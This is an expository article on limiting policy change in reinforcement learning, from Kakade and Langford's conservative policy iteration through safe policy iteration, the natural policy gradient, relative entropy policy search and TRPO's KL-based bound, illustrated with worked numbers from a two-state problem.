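# Limits on how far a learned policy may move from a reference policy: from conservative policy iteration to KL-constrained fine-tuning

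## Policies, returns and the distance between two policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts its behaviour towards those that did well. Its data come from its current behaviour, so they become a poorer guide the further the new behaviour departs from the old. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced conservative policy iteration, which mixes a little of a new policy into the old one and comes with a guarantee about the result. Many later methods also limit the size of the change, and developers of language models apply a related idea when they penalise a model for drifting from a fixed reference model. What such a limit guarantees depends on how the change is measured and from which policy.

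### A problem with two states

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

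*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) describes a problem with two states, i and j, in each of which the learner can stay or switch to the other. Staying in i gives a reward of 1, staying in j gives a reward of 2, and switching gives no reward. The best policy is to move to j and stay there. Suppose, for illustration, that the learner starts in i and follows a policy π_old that switches with probability 0.01 in either state.

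The return J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the learner in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead. A policy that always stays in i has a return of 100, the best possible policy has 198, and π_old has 131.9. (Notation varies in the literature. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write η for the return, and Kakade and Langford multiply it by 1−γ, which removes a factor of 1/(1−γ) from some of their formulas.)

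The advantage A(s,a) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. It is the expected return from taking the action once and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy from the start. Under π_old, switching out of i raises the expected return from 131.9 to 163.5, an advantage of 31.6. Staying has an advantage of −0.3, which is close to zero because π_old stays 99 times in 100 and the advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, always average to zero.

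### Small changes in action, large changes in state

If a new policy switches out of i with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01 and behaves as before in j, one action in one state becomes one percentage point more likely, but the average stay in i falls from 100 steps to 50.

The state distribution records how often the learner visits each state, with the same discount on later steps:

d(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

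State j's share of the state distribution rises from 0.33 under π_old to 0.50 under the new policy. A change of only 0.01 in the action probabilities causes this shift of 0.17 because the policy acts at every step, and each extra switch changes the state from which the following steps begin.

This matters when predicting a new policy's return from old data. The natural estimate of the gain weights the advantages under π_old by the new policy's action probabilities and averages over the states that π_old visited. Adding this estimate to J(π_old) gives a surrogate objective, written L. In the example, the estimated gain is 21.3, while the true gain is 16.0. The estimate is too high because all of the improvement comes from decisions in i, where the new policy spends less time than the old policy did. For a small enough change in policy, the error is negligible next to the gain, but we can't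 tell from the estimate alone how small the change must be. For that we need a measure of the distance between the two policies.

### Total variation, probability ratio and KL divergence

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. It ranges from 0 to 1. In state i, the TV between the old and new policies is 0.01.

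*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves that the total variation distance between two policies' state distributions is at most γ/(1−γ) times the distance between their action distributions, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. (The paper states the result for the sum of absolute differences, which doubles the factor.) At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99. The average distance between action distributions in the example is 0.0067, so the state distributions can differ by at most 0.66, about four times the actual difference of 0.17. If the action change were three times as large, the bound would exceed 1 and exclude nothing, because total variation distance is never more than 1.

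The probability ratio is the new policy's probability of a single action divided by the old policy's. It can be large even where the total variation is tiny. For example, the ratio is 2 for switching out of i and 0.99 for staying.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio:

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

The average uses the probabilities of p, the distribution named first. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and in state i, KL(new‖old) is 0.0039 nats while KL(old‖new) is 0.0031 nats.

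The asymmetry is mild here, but in other cases one divergence is finite and the other infinite. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one always takes the first. KL(new‖old) is then ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(old‖new) is infinite because the new policy never takes the second action. A limit on KL(new‖old) thus allows the new policy to drop actions but not to add ones the old policy never took. A limit on KL(old‖new) has the opposite effect. Schulman and colleagues limit KL(old‖new) and Achiam and colleagues limit KL(new‖old), though the choice hardly matters for very small steps.

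Theorems about returns tend to come out in total variation, whereas the algorithms mostly limit KL. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The bound holds for either direction of the divergence. How loose it is depends on the distributions, as a second, more evenly balanced pair shows.

| | Switching goes from 0.01 to 0.02 | Switching goes from 0.50 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.100 |
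| Ratio for switching | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Ratio for staying | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| KL(new‖old), nats | 0.0039 | 0.0201 |
| KL(old‖new), nats | 0.0031 | 0.0204 |
| Pinsker's bound from KL(new‖old) | 0.044 | 0.1003 |

The bound is almost exact for the balanced pair but more than four times too large for the rare action. Schulman and colleagues, for example, use the simpler inequality TV² ≤ KL, which makes the bound on TV looser by a factor of √2.

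Pinsker's inequality is vacuous when the KL divergence is above 2 nats, because its upper bound on total variation exceeds 1. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends a less familiar bound, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite divergence. When the divergence is small, as in a single cautious update, this bound is about √2 times looser than Pinsker's.

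A limit on KL divergence implies a limit on total variation, but the converse does not hold in general, as *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) notes. If the new policy gives probability 0.01 to an action that had probability zero under the old one, the total variation can be 0.01 while KL(new‖old) is infinite.

### From one step to a whole sequence

So far the distances compare two policies in one state. To compare them over a whole sequence of steps, one starts from the probability of the sequence, which Jamieson, in lecture notes on statistical reinforcement learning, writes as a product: the probability of the first state, then for each step the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Two policies in the same environment share every factor except the action probabilities. When one takes the logarithm of the ratio of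 the two products, the shared factors cancel and a sum remains, one term for each action. Averaging that sum gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

KL(new‖old over the sequence) = Σₜ E[KL(new‖old in state sₜ)]

The average is over the states visited by the new policy, which is the one named first in the divergence. In the two-state problem, the policies differ only in state i, where the new policy spends an average of 54.5 of the first hundred steps. Each step in i contributes 0.0039 nats, so the divergence over the hundred steps is 54.5 × 0.0039, or 0.21 nats.

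The sum grows with the length of the text. If two language models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, they differ by 10 nats over a thousand tokens. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 2.2 on the total variation distance, which is vacuous because that distance cannot exceed 1. Canonne's bound gives 0.99998, which is hardly more useful. A limit per token is therefore much looser than the same numerical limit on a long answer as a whole.

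A limit on the individual steps can apply to the average over states or to the worst state. Suppose the old policy reaches a state once in 10,000 steps, and the new policy raises the probability of some action there from 0.01 to 0.99. The divergence in that state is 4.5 nats, but it adds only 0.00045 nats to the average over the old policy's states. If the new policy's other changes lead it to that state often, the average badly understates the difference between the policies. The worst-state distance accounts for such a state however rarely the old policy reaches it, but it requires a check in every state. Schulman and colleagues call this impractical for large problems and instead use an average over the states the old policy visits.

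### Penalties, constraints and the two anchors

Given a distance D, one can keep a policy close to the reference with either a constraint, which maximises L(π) over the policies with D ≤ δ, or a penalty, which maximises L(π) − βD over all policies. A suitable β will often give the same result as a given δ, but it changes as training proceeds and depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, whereas a constraint limits the distance to δ at any reward scale.

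A penalty still implies a limit on distance. If a policy's penalised return J − βD is at least as high as the reference policy's, then its distance D from the reference policy is at most its gain in return divided by β. This limit is looser when larger rewards are available.

The other choice is the anchor, the policy from which distance is measured. It can be the current policy π_old, which is the policy just before an update and so changes at every step of training, or a reference policy π_ref, which stays fixed throughout. The set of policies within a stated distance of π_old is called the trust region. A limit around π_old restricts how far each update can move the policy, while a limit around π_ref restricts how far training as a whole can move it from π_ref.

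The two-state problem shows how far a policy can move from its starting point even when every update is small. Let the limit be 0.004 nats of KL(new‖old) in every state, and let each update raise the probability of switching out of i by 0.0098. The first update, from 0.01 to 0.0198, has a divergence of 0.0038 nats and every later one has less, so all of them are permitted. After a hundred updates the learner switches out of i with probability 0.99. The hundred step divergences add up to only 0.045 nats, but the divergence between the last policy and the first is 4.5 nats, a hundred times as much. This cannot happen with total variation, which obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from start to finish is never more than the sum of the steps. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so dividing the same change into more steps makes the sum smaller.

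In the same problem, Kakade followed the ordinary gradient of the average reward, in effect with infinitely small steps, from a policy that spent a fifth of its time in j. The ordinary gradient weights each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it, so the policy learned to stay in i faster than it learned to stay in j. It then visited j less, which slowed learning there further. The share of time spent in j fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷ before the policy eventually reached the optimum, even though no single step was large and the steps followed the correct reward.

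A policy can improve by moving far from where it started. In the illustration, the hundred updates raise the return from 131.9 to 194.1, close to the maximum of 198. If the first policy had served as π_ref, with the same limit of 0.004 nats around it, training would have had to stop after one update, at a return of 147.6.

The comparison changes if the reward is wrong. Suppose the designers value only staying in i, and the reward of 2 for staying in j is a mistake. The training reward is then a proxy, and the hundred updates reduce the true return from 66.1 to 0.02. The limit around π_ref prevents most of this loss, but the one update it permits still reduces the true return to 49.4, about a quarter below its original value, while moving the policy less than 0.004 nats from π_ref.

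## 2002: conservative policy iteration mixes a little of the new policy into the old

In the two-state problem, the estimated gain was too high because the new policy visited different states from the old one. Kakade and Langford designed conservative policy iteration to account for this error, and their theorem gives a mixing fraction small enough to guarantee that the return rises. They intended the algorithm to address weaknesses in two older families of methods.

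### Where greedy updates and policy gradients fail

Policy iteration, the classical method, works out the value V(s) of every state, which is the expected return from starting in s and following the current policy. It then switches, in every state at once, to the action that looks best according to those values. With exact values this greedy update never lowers the return, and repeating it leads to an optimal policy. In a large problem, however, the values are only estimates. If every estimate is within ε_V of the truth, a greedy update can still lower the return by as much as

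2γε_V/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 times the error. If the error is 0.5% of the range of possible returns, the bound allows a loss of 99% of that range, so it is nearly vacuous.

Policy gradient methods instead change the policy a little in the direction that raises the return fastest. A small enough step along the true gradient raises the return, but the learner has to estimate the gradient from its own experience. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left. A policy that picks actions at random takes an average of 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps to reach the goal from the far left, or more than 10¹⁵ steps for n = 50. Until then every reward is zero, and so is any sensible estimate of the gradient. That estimate is close to the true gradient in size but gives no direction in which to change the policy. The plateau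 in the two-state problem has a similar cause, since the policy there almost stopped visiting j.

Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can start each run in a state drawn from a restart distribution μ, which the designer chooses. This requires less than full knowledge of the environment, but much more than a single unbroken run of experience. The algorithm then tries to improve the return from μ instead of from the real starting distribution, D. If μ is spread widely, states that the current policy would rarely reach still count toward the return being improved.

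### The performance difference lemma

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns. Let the learner follow a new policy π′ through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, while V and the advantage A still refer to the old policy π. Successive terms of the following sum cancel, leaving only the first value:

−V(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ (γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

Both policies start from the same distribution, so J(π) is the average of V(s₀). Adding the rewards that π′ collects gives

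J(π′) − J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))]

Given the state and action at time t, the expected value of the bracket is exactly the advantage A(sₜ,aₜ). The discounted sum over time is 1/(1−γ) times an average over the state distribution, which gives the performance difference lemma:

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) E[A(s,a)], with s from d_π′ and a from π′

The true gain depends on the old policy's advantages in the states that the new policy visits. In the two-state problem, raising the probability of switching out of i from 0.01 to 0.02 gives an expected advantage of 0.319 in i and zero in j. The new policy spends 0.501 of its discounted time in i, so the true gain is 100 × 0.501 × 0.319, or 16.0. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's share, 0.668, and gives 21.3.

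The lemma also explains the greedy bound. An error of ε_V in the values changes an action's estimated worth by at most γε_V, so the action that looks best can be worse than the old policy's choice by at most 2γε_V. If the new policy's choice is worse by that much in every state it visits, the loss is 2γε_V/(1−γ).

### The mixture update and its bound

Conservative policy iteration takes a candidate policy π′, typically an approximately greedy one, and mixes it into the old policy with weight α:

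π_new(a|s) = (1−α)π_old(a|s) + απ′(a|s)

At every step, π_new takes its action from π′ with probability α and from π_old otherwise.

Let g(s) be the expected advantage of π′ in state s, relative to the old policy. The policy advantage 𝔸 is the average of g(s) over the states the old policy visits, starting from μ. Let ε be the largest value of |g(s)| in any state. From here on, we multiply returns and advantages by 1−γ, as Kakade and Langford do, so returns lie between 0 and the maximum reward R. The lemma has the same form on this scale.

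The old policy's advantages average to zero in every state, so the expected advantage of the mixture in s is just αg(s). By the lemma, the gain from the update is

α Σₜ γᵗ E_new[g(sₜ)]

where E_new averages over the states that π_new visits at time t. These states are unknown before the update, but the coin tosses limit how much they can differ from the old policy's states. With probability (1−α)ᵗ, no action has yet come from π′ by time t. In that case the state at time t has exactly the same distribution as under π_old.

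In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − (1−α)ᵗ, at least one action has come from π′ and the state could be anywhere. But g is never below −ε, and its average under the old policy is never above ε, so each of these cases can cost at most 2ε relative to the old policy's states:

E_new[g(sₜ)] ≥ E_old[g(sₜ)] − 2ε(1 − (1−α)ᵗ)

Summed over time with the discount, the first term on the right comes to 𝔸/(1−γ). The second is a difference between two geometric series:

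2ε [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−α))] = 2εαγ / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))]

Multiplying both by α gives the theorem:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ (α/(1−γ)) · (𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α)))

For small α, the estimated gain grows in proportion to α, while the penalty grows with α². Any candidate with a positive policy advantage therefore yields an improvement if α is small enough, even if it chooses badly in some states. At α = 1 the penalty is 2γε/(1−γ), the same form as in the greedy bound. Kakade and Langford state that the bound is exact for every α in a two-state example, which they do not give.

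To choose α in practice, they replace ε with its largest possible value, R, and simplify the denominator. The best step under this looser bound, and the gain it guarantees, are

α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) and J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ 𝔸²/(8R)

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the step size is α = 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The new policy takes an action from π′ about once every 400 time steps, and raising the return from its lowest possible value to its highest would take 800 such gains. The guaranteed gain is half the increase in the surrogate objective for the same α, because the bound subtracts the other half to allow for the change in which states the policy visits.

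The update limits the total variation distance between the old and new policies to α in every state. It also limits KL(old‖new) to −ln(1−α), because each action keeps at least 1−α times its old probability. KL(new‖old) has no such limit, because π′ may take actions that the old policy never takes.

### The full algorithm

To get good candidate policies, Kakade and Langford assume a greedy policy chooser, a subroutine that returns a policy whose policy advantage is within ε_G of the largest possible. (They use ε for this error as well as for the two quantities above.) One way to build a chooser is to fit a function to the advantages. The fitting error, measured at the worst action in each state, only has to average at most ε_G/2 over the states that the current policy visits. This condition is much weaker than the one in the greedy bound, which limits the error in every state.

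With ε_G known, each round has four steps:

1. Call the chooser to obtain a candidate π′.
2. Run trials from μ to estimate 𝔸 to within ε_G/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε_G/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, subtract ε_G/3 from the estimate, use the result in place of 𝔸 to set α, mix in π′ and start again.

For step 2, the learner follows the current policy from a restart and, at each step, selects the current state with probability 1−γ. Once it selects a state, it tries a random action there and records the rewards that follow. The estimate weights these rewards by the candidate's probability of that action minus the current policy's.

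Subtracting ε_G/3 in the last step keeps the algorithm from overestimating 𝔸. Whenever the algorithm updates, the value it uses is at least ε_G/3, so the return from μ rises by at least (ε_G/3)²/(8R) = ε_G²/(72R). The return cannot exceed R, so the algorithm must stop within 72R²/ε_G² calls to the chooser. When it stops, the candidate's true policy advantage is below ε_G, and no other policy can have an advantage of 2ε_G or more. Because the estimates come from samples, these guarantees hold with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is a failure probability the designer sets in advance.

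In the example with R = 1, a chooser error of 0.1 allows up to 7,200 calls. With two actions and a 5% chance of failure over the whole procedure, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) requires about 360,000 trials per call, or 2.6 billion trials in the worst case.

The number of rounds and the number of samples in each both grow as 1/ε_G², so the total number of samples grows as 1/ε_G⁴. In *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022) reduced the total from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³, where ε is the target accuracy, by reusing samples from earlier rounds. They treat the algorithm as a local search among policies, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the parameters that represent a policy. A method that follows the gradient with respect to the parameters can stop where that gradient is zero, even though the policy could still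 improve.

### How good the final policy is

When the algorithm stops, every possible change looks nearly worthless on average over the current policy's states. An optimal policy π* may spend its time elsewhere. By the performance difference lemma, its lead over the final policy is 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of its actions in the states it visits itself. To convert one average into the other, Kakade and Langford multiply by the largest ratio between the two state distributions:

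J_D(π*) − J_D(π) ≤ (2ε_G/(1−γ)) · maxₛ [d_π*,D(s)/d_π,μ(s)]

The subscripts D and μ show where the runs start. The largest ratio is the distribution-mismatch factor. It is never below 1, and it is huge if the optimal policy often visits a state that the current policy almost never reaches. On the plateau in the two-state problem, where the share of time in j fell to 10⁻⁷, it is about ten million. Restarts keep it under control. Each run from μ starts in s with probability μ(s), so d_π,μ(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), and the lead is at most

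(2ε_G/(1−γ)²) · maxₛ [d_π*,D(s)/μ(s)]

The restart distribution μ does not affect the limit on the number of calls, but it can affect whether the resulting policy is good. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of the states that a good policy visits.

Even when the mismatch factor is 1, the quality bound is useful only if the chooser error is small. In the example, a chooser error of 0.1 gives a bound of 2 on the gap from the optimal return, which cannot exceed 1. The 7,200 calls therefore guarantee improvement but not a near-optimal result. To guarantee a return within 0.1 of the best, the chooser error must be 0.005, which raises the limit on calls to 2.88 million. With a mismatch factor of 10, the limit for the same guarantee is 288 million.

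### What the theorem assumes

Monotonic improvement applies to the return from the restart distribution μ. The return from the real starting distribution D can fall during training, and Kakade and Langford say that in general one cannot improve both returns at every update. They suggest restarting from a mixture of μ and D, which makes joint improvement possible, but they do not prove a result for the mixture.

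The theorem's guarantee also covers only the reward that the learner receives. V, A and 𝔸 are all defined by that reward, so if it is a proxy, the theorem guarantees that the proxy return rises but not that the true return does. An accurate chooser does not fix this, because it only finds better ways to raise the proxy return.

The theorem limits how far each step moves from the current policy, so it does not limit the total distance from the starting policy. In the example, the smallest step the algorithm takes is 1/1,200. After 7,200 such steps, the starting policy's weight in the mixture is about e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, so almost every action comes from one of the later candidates.

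The coin-toss argument works only for mixtures, but in 2015 Schulman and colleagues derived a bound for any stochastic policy. Mixtures are also awkward to store, because the learner has to keep every candidate it has mixed in. If each candidate is a neural network, the learner has to store 7,200 networks after 7,200 updates.

### Guarantee against speed

Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, asked whether the stronger guarantee of conservative policy iteration is worth the extra time. The paper compares it with plain approximate policy iteration, which switches fully to the approximately greedy policy at each iteration. Both methods have bounds on the final loss that multiply the error in choosing the greedy policy by a constant, which reflects how well the chosen state distribution covers the relevant states. For the conservative method, this constant depends only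 on the states that an optimal policy visits, while for the plain method it has to allow for the states that any sequence of policies might reach.

The difference between the two methods' constants can be infinite. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2013) gives an example in which the first state offers infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No distribution can give every one of these states a probability above some fixed positive number, so the plain method's constant is infinite whatever distribution the designer picks. The conservative method's constant is 1 if the designer restarts the learner in the states the optimal policy visits, in the right proportions.

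The drawback of the conservative method is that it needs a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε², compared with log(1/ε) for the plain method. Reducing the error ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds with the conservative method, but only twice as many with the plain one. In a trial on a problem with 100 states, conservative policy iteration as published took several million iterations to stop, and Scherrer left it out of the main experiments.

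Two faster variants took its place. The first tried a range of larger steps at each update and kept the best, and the second fixed α at 0.1. On about 800 randomly generated problems, the first usually settled within ten iterations, and both did significantly better than the plain method, which had the worst average performance and varied most from run to run. As the theory predicts, their advantage shrank in more random environments, because randomness spreads every policy's visits over more states.

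These results support cautious updates, but not the step size in the theorem. A step of 0.1 is 40 times what the theorem prescribes in the earlier example. At that step, with ε at its maximum of 1, the 2002 bound would allow a loss of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scherrer expected a sufficiently small fixed step to recover monotonic improvement but did not formalise the claim.

The method with the best overall results in the 2014 experiments is cautious without mixing policies. It adapts an older algorithm, policy search by dynamic programming, to problems without a fixed end. It uses the newest policy for the first action, the one before it for the second, and so on back through the sequence. Its guarantee is almost as good as the conservative method's and needs only about log(1/ε) rounds, though it too must store every policy. This comparison assumes that the chooser is equally accurate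 in every method. Scherrer notes that this may be unfair, because the chooser's problem is harder in some methods than in others.

### Safe policy iteration

Much of the slowness comes from worst-case assumptions in the prescribed step, which assumes that π′ disagrees completely with the old policy and that its advantages are as spread out as possible. In 2013, Pirotta and colleagues introduced safe policy iteration, which uses the actual disagreement and spread instead. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) tightened the bound further by averaging the disagreement over states instead of using the largest disagreement at any state.

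Their proof does not need the coin tosses. It uses the γ/(1−γ) bound from the previous section on the shift in the state distribution. A shift in the state distribution can change the average of g by at most the size of the shift times the span of g, its largest value minus its smallest. For a mixture with weight α, this gives

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ α𝔸/(1−γ) − α² (γ/(1−γ)²) · TV(π′,π_old) · span(g)

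where TV is the average over the old policy's states. The best step is (1−γ)𝔸/(2γ·TV·span(g)), or 1 if that is smaller.

The two-state problem shows how conservative the worst-case assumptions are. Here π_old is the same as before, γ = 0.99, and π′ is the optimal policy. Gains are measured on the previous section's scale, without the factor of 1−γ.

| Choice of step | α | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
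|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed step of 2002 | 0.00026 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Best step under the full 2002 bound | 0.0023 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Safe policy iteration | 0.0052 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Complete switch to π′ | 1 | none | 66.1 |

Safe policy iteration guarantees almost 20 times as much improvement as the prescribed step, but it achieves only a seventh of the available gain. In this example, the values are exact and switching completely to the new policy is the right choice. The cautious methods are meant for cases where the learner cannot know that a complete switch is right.

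As the current policy approaches its target, the permitted step grows, eventually to 1. Metelli and colleagues prove that safe policy iteration reaches the optimum in a finite number of updates if values are exact, the optimal policy is unique and every state has a positive probability of being visited. The 2002 algorithm only approaches the optimum, because its step is always below 1. Under the new bound, the greedy policy is not always the best target, because a policy with a slightly smaller advantage but closer to the current one may permit a larger guaranteed gain. Another variant sets a separate mixing weight for each state and leaves the policy unchanged wherever π′ offers no advantage.

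### Beyond the tabular case

These step sizes depend on advantages, which a large system usually estimates with a learned value function such as a neural network. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the earlier guarantees fail in this setting because they require accurate values for essentially every state and action. This criticism applies more to later practice than to the 2002 algorithm. Kakade and Langford measure 𝔸 with fresh trials, so errors in the chooser's value function can slow progress but don't invalidate the guarantee. An algorithm that relies on a learned value function instead of fresh trials no longer has this guarantee.

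Eshwar and colleagues constrain the value estimate so that it never exceeds the true value. Let Q(s,a) be the true expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and let f be an estimate of Q. Replacing f(s,a) with the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step gives an updated estimate, Tf. If Tf is at least as high as f for every state and action, applying T repeatedly never lowers the estimate and converges to Q, so f is nowhere above Q. In each round, the method considers the functions it can represent that satisfy this condition and are nowhere below the previous estimate, and picks one as far from that estimate as possible.

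The conservative version then mixes in a greedy policy, with a step size that maximises a lower bound on the new policy's return. The bound measures improvement from the estimate f, not from the old policy's true return, so the true return may fall even though the estimates improve monotonically. If the true return is 10 and the estimate is 7, a guaranteed improvement of 0.5 means that the new return is at least 7.5, so the return could fall by as much as 2.5.

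In tests with 50-state inventory and chain problems, where the algorithms had a full model of the environment, the version that uses the new value estimates with an ordinary greedy update had the best average results. The conservative version was competitive but varied more between runs on the inventory problem. On simulated robots, the researchers penalized violations of the inequalities instead of enforcing them exactly, and small violations occurred early in training. That version matched or beat a standard algorithm on five tasks, but it did not include the conservative mixing step. The method can also stall. If no function it can represent both satisfies the inequalities and improves on the current estimate, the estimate stops rising even when a better policy exists.

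## 2010–2015: trust-region policy optimisation extends the bound to any stochastic policy

The 2002 theorem covers only mixtures, and neural networks are hard to mix. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and switches with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)). If one policy switches 50% of the time and another 99%, an equal mixture of them switches 74.5% of the time, but a policy with the average of their parameters switches 91% of the time. Following the exact mixture requires storing both networks. The learner could instead train a single network to imitate the mixture, but the theorem doesn't cover errors in the imitation. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) also notes that conservative policy iteration rarely converges easily when the learner approximates its functions, and that its bounds depend on values that the learner would have to recompute before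 every update.

Schulman and colleagues call mixture policies "unwieldy and restrictive". They proved a similar bound for any two stochastic policies and used it to build an algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Two earlier methods had already controlled how far an update moves a policy's behaviour, but neither included a formula for the worst-case loss from a step of a given size.

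### The natural policy gradient

The ordinary gradient gives the direction in which the return rises fastest for a parameter change of a given length. But parameter changes of the same length can affect behaviour very differently. In the one-parameter policy, raising θ by 0.2 can move the switching probability from 0.50 to 0.55 or from 0.010 to 0.012, depending on the starting value of θ. The KL divergence is about 25 times larger in the first case.

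Kakade proposed measuring the length of a step with the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[∇ln π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s)ᵀ]

where the average is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there. For a small parameter change Δ, the KL divergence averaged over these states is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, whichever policy comes first. The direction that gains the most return for a given divergence is F⁻¹∇J, the natural gradient. For the one-parameter policy, F is p(1−p), where p is the switching probability. Dividing by F multiplies the gradient by 4 at p = 0.5 and by about 100 at p = 0.01.

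In the two-state problem, the natural gradient reached the optimal policy about ten million times sooner than the ordinary gradient. When each state has its own parameter, both the gradient and F are proportional to how often the policy visits the state, so the visit frequency cancels and learning in j no longer slows when visits to j become rare. Kakade calculated the gradients exactly in this example, but a learner that relied on samples would still have little data from a state it seldom visited.

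Kakade also tried the method on Tetris. Greedy policy iteration improved quickly and then became much worse, while the ordinary gradient made little progress. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly than the greedy method at first, but its policy did not deteriorate. On a board of half the height, the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

Kakade proved that the natural gradient points towards the greedy policy, at least for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from normalisation. As the step in that direction grows without limit, the policy comes to choose only the actions with the highest values under a linear estimate. The direction therefore resembles the greedy candidate in conservative policy iteration, and the designer still has to choose the step size. Kakade suggested a line search, which tries steps of different lengths in that direction.

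### Relative entropy policy search

In 2003, Bagnell and Schneider showed that the Fisher length of a step approximates the KL divergence between the paths that the old and new policies generate. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, took this as their starting point and replaced the approximation with an explicit limit. Their method maximises the average reward subject to

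KL(p_new‖q) ≤ δ

Here p_new(s,a) is the share of time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s in the long run, and q(s,a) is the same share in the observed data. If the data come from the current policy, the solution has a simple form:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(B(s,a)/η)

B(s,a) is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, so actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. A tighter limit δ leads to a larger η and a smaller change. The algorithm finds η and the values together by minimising a convex function, so any local minimum it finds is also a global one.

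A limit on p_new restricts changes in both the states a policy visits and the actions it takes. In the earlier example, the probability of switching out of i rises from 0.01 to 0.02. In the long run, the old policy divides its time equally between the two states, while the new one spends two-thirds of its time in j. The divergence between the joint distributions is 0.058 nats, of which the actions contribute only 0.0013. The same numerical limit is therefore much stricter here than it would be on the actions alone. However, the new policy's state distribution must also be consistent with the environment, which adds constraints to the problem. Schulman and colleagues avoid these constraints by limiting only the action probabilities, and they describe the optimisation that Peters and colleagues need at every update as computationally demanding.

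On three small problems, averaged over 150 runs, relative entropy policy search did better than both the ordinary and the natural gradient. It also learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill faster than SARSA, a standard value-based method. In simulated robot table tennis, where the learner chose among ready-made strokes, the result depended heavily on the starting policy. Learning that began at a success rate of about 24% could stall at about 39%, while a better starting policy led to rates of up to about 59%. The designer has to choose δ to suit the problem and the number of samples, and Peters and colleagues warn that too large a value can destroy the policy.

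### A bound for any two policies

TRPO starts from the surrogate objective, here with returns on their original scale, without the extra factor of 1−γ:

L(π_new) = J(π_old) + (1/(1−γ)) E[A(s,a)], with s from d_π_old and a from π_new

The surrogate L and the true return J have the same value and gradient at π_old, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J.

The theorem of Schulman and colleagues limits the error for larger steps. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state under the old policy. Then

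J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − (4εγ/(1−γ)²) · α²

Because TV² ≤ KL, it follows that

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · maxₛ KL(π_old‖π_new in s), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" redefines α as a distance that can be calculated for any pair of policies, however the new one was produced. In the 2002 bound, α was a mixing weight that the learner chose. The new bound has a factor of 2 in the paper's 2015 conference version and 4 in the revised version. The conference version's theorem also defines ε as the largest expected advantage in a state, instead of the largest advantage of a single action.

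### Coupling the two policies

To prove the theorem, Schulman and colleagues let both policies act on the same random numbers. In state i of the two-state problem, for example, both policies use the same number u, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The old policy switches if u is below 0.01, and the new one switches if u is below 0.02. They choose different actions only if u falls between these values, which happens with probability 0.01, the total variation distance. This arrangement is called a coupling, and any two distributions have one in which the probability of disagreement is no larger than their total variation distance.

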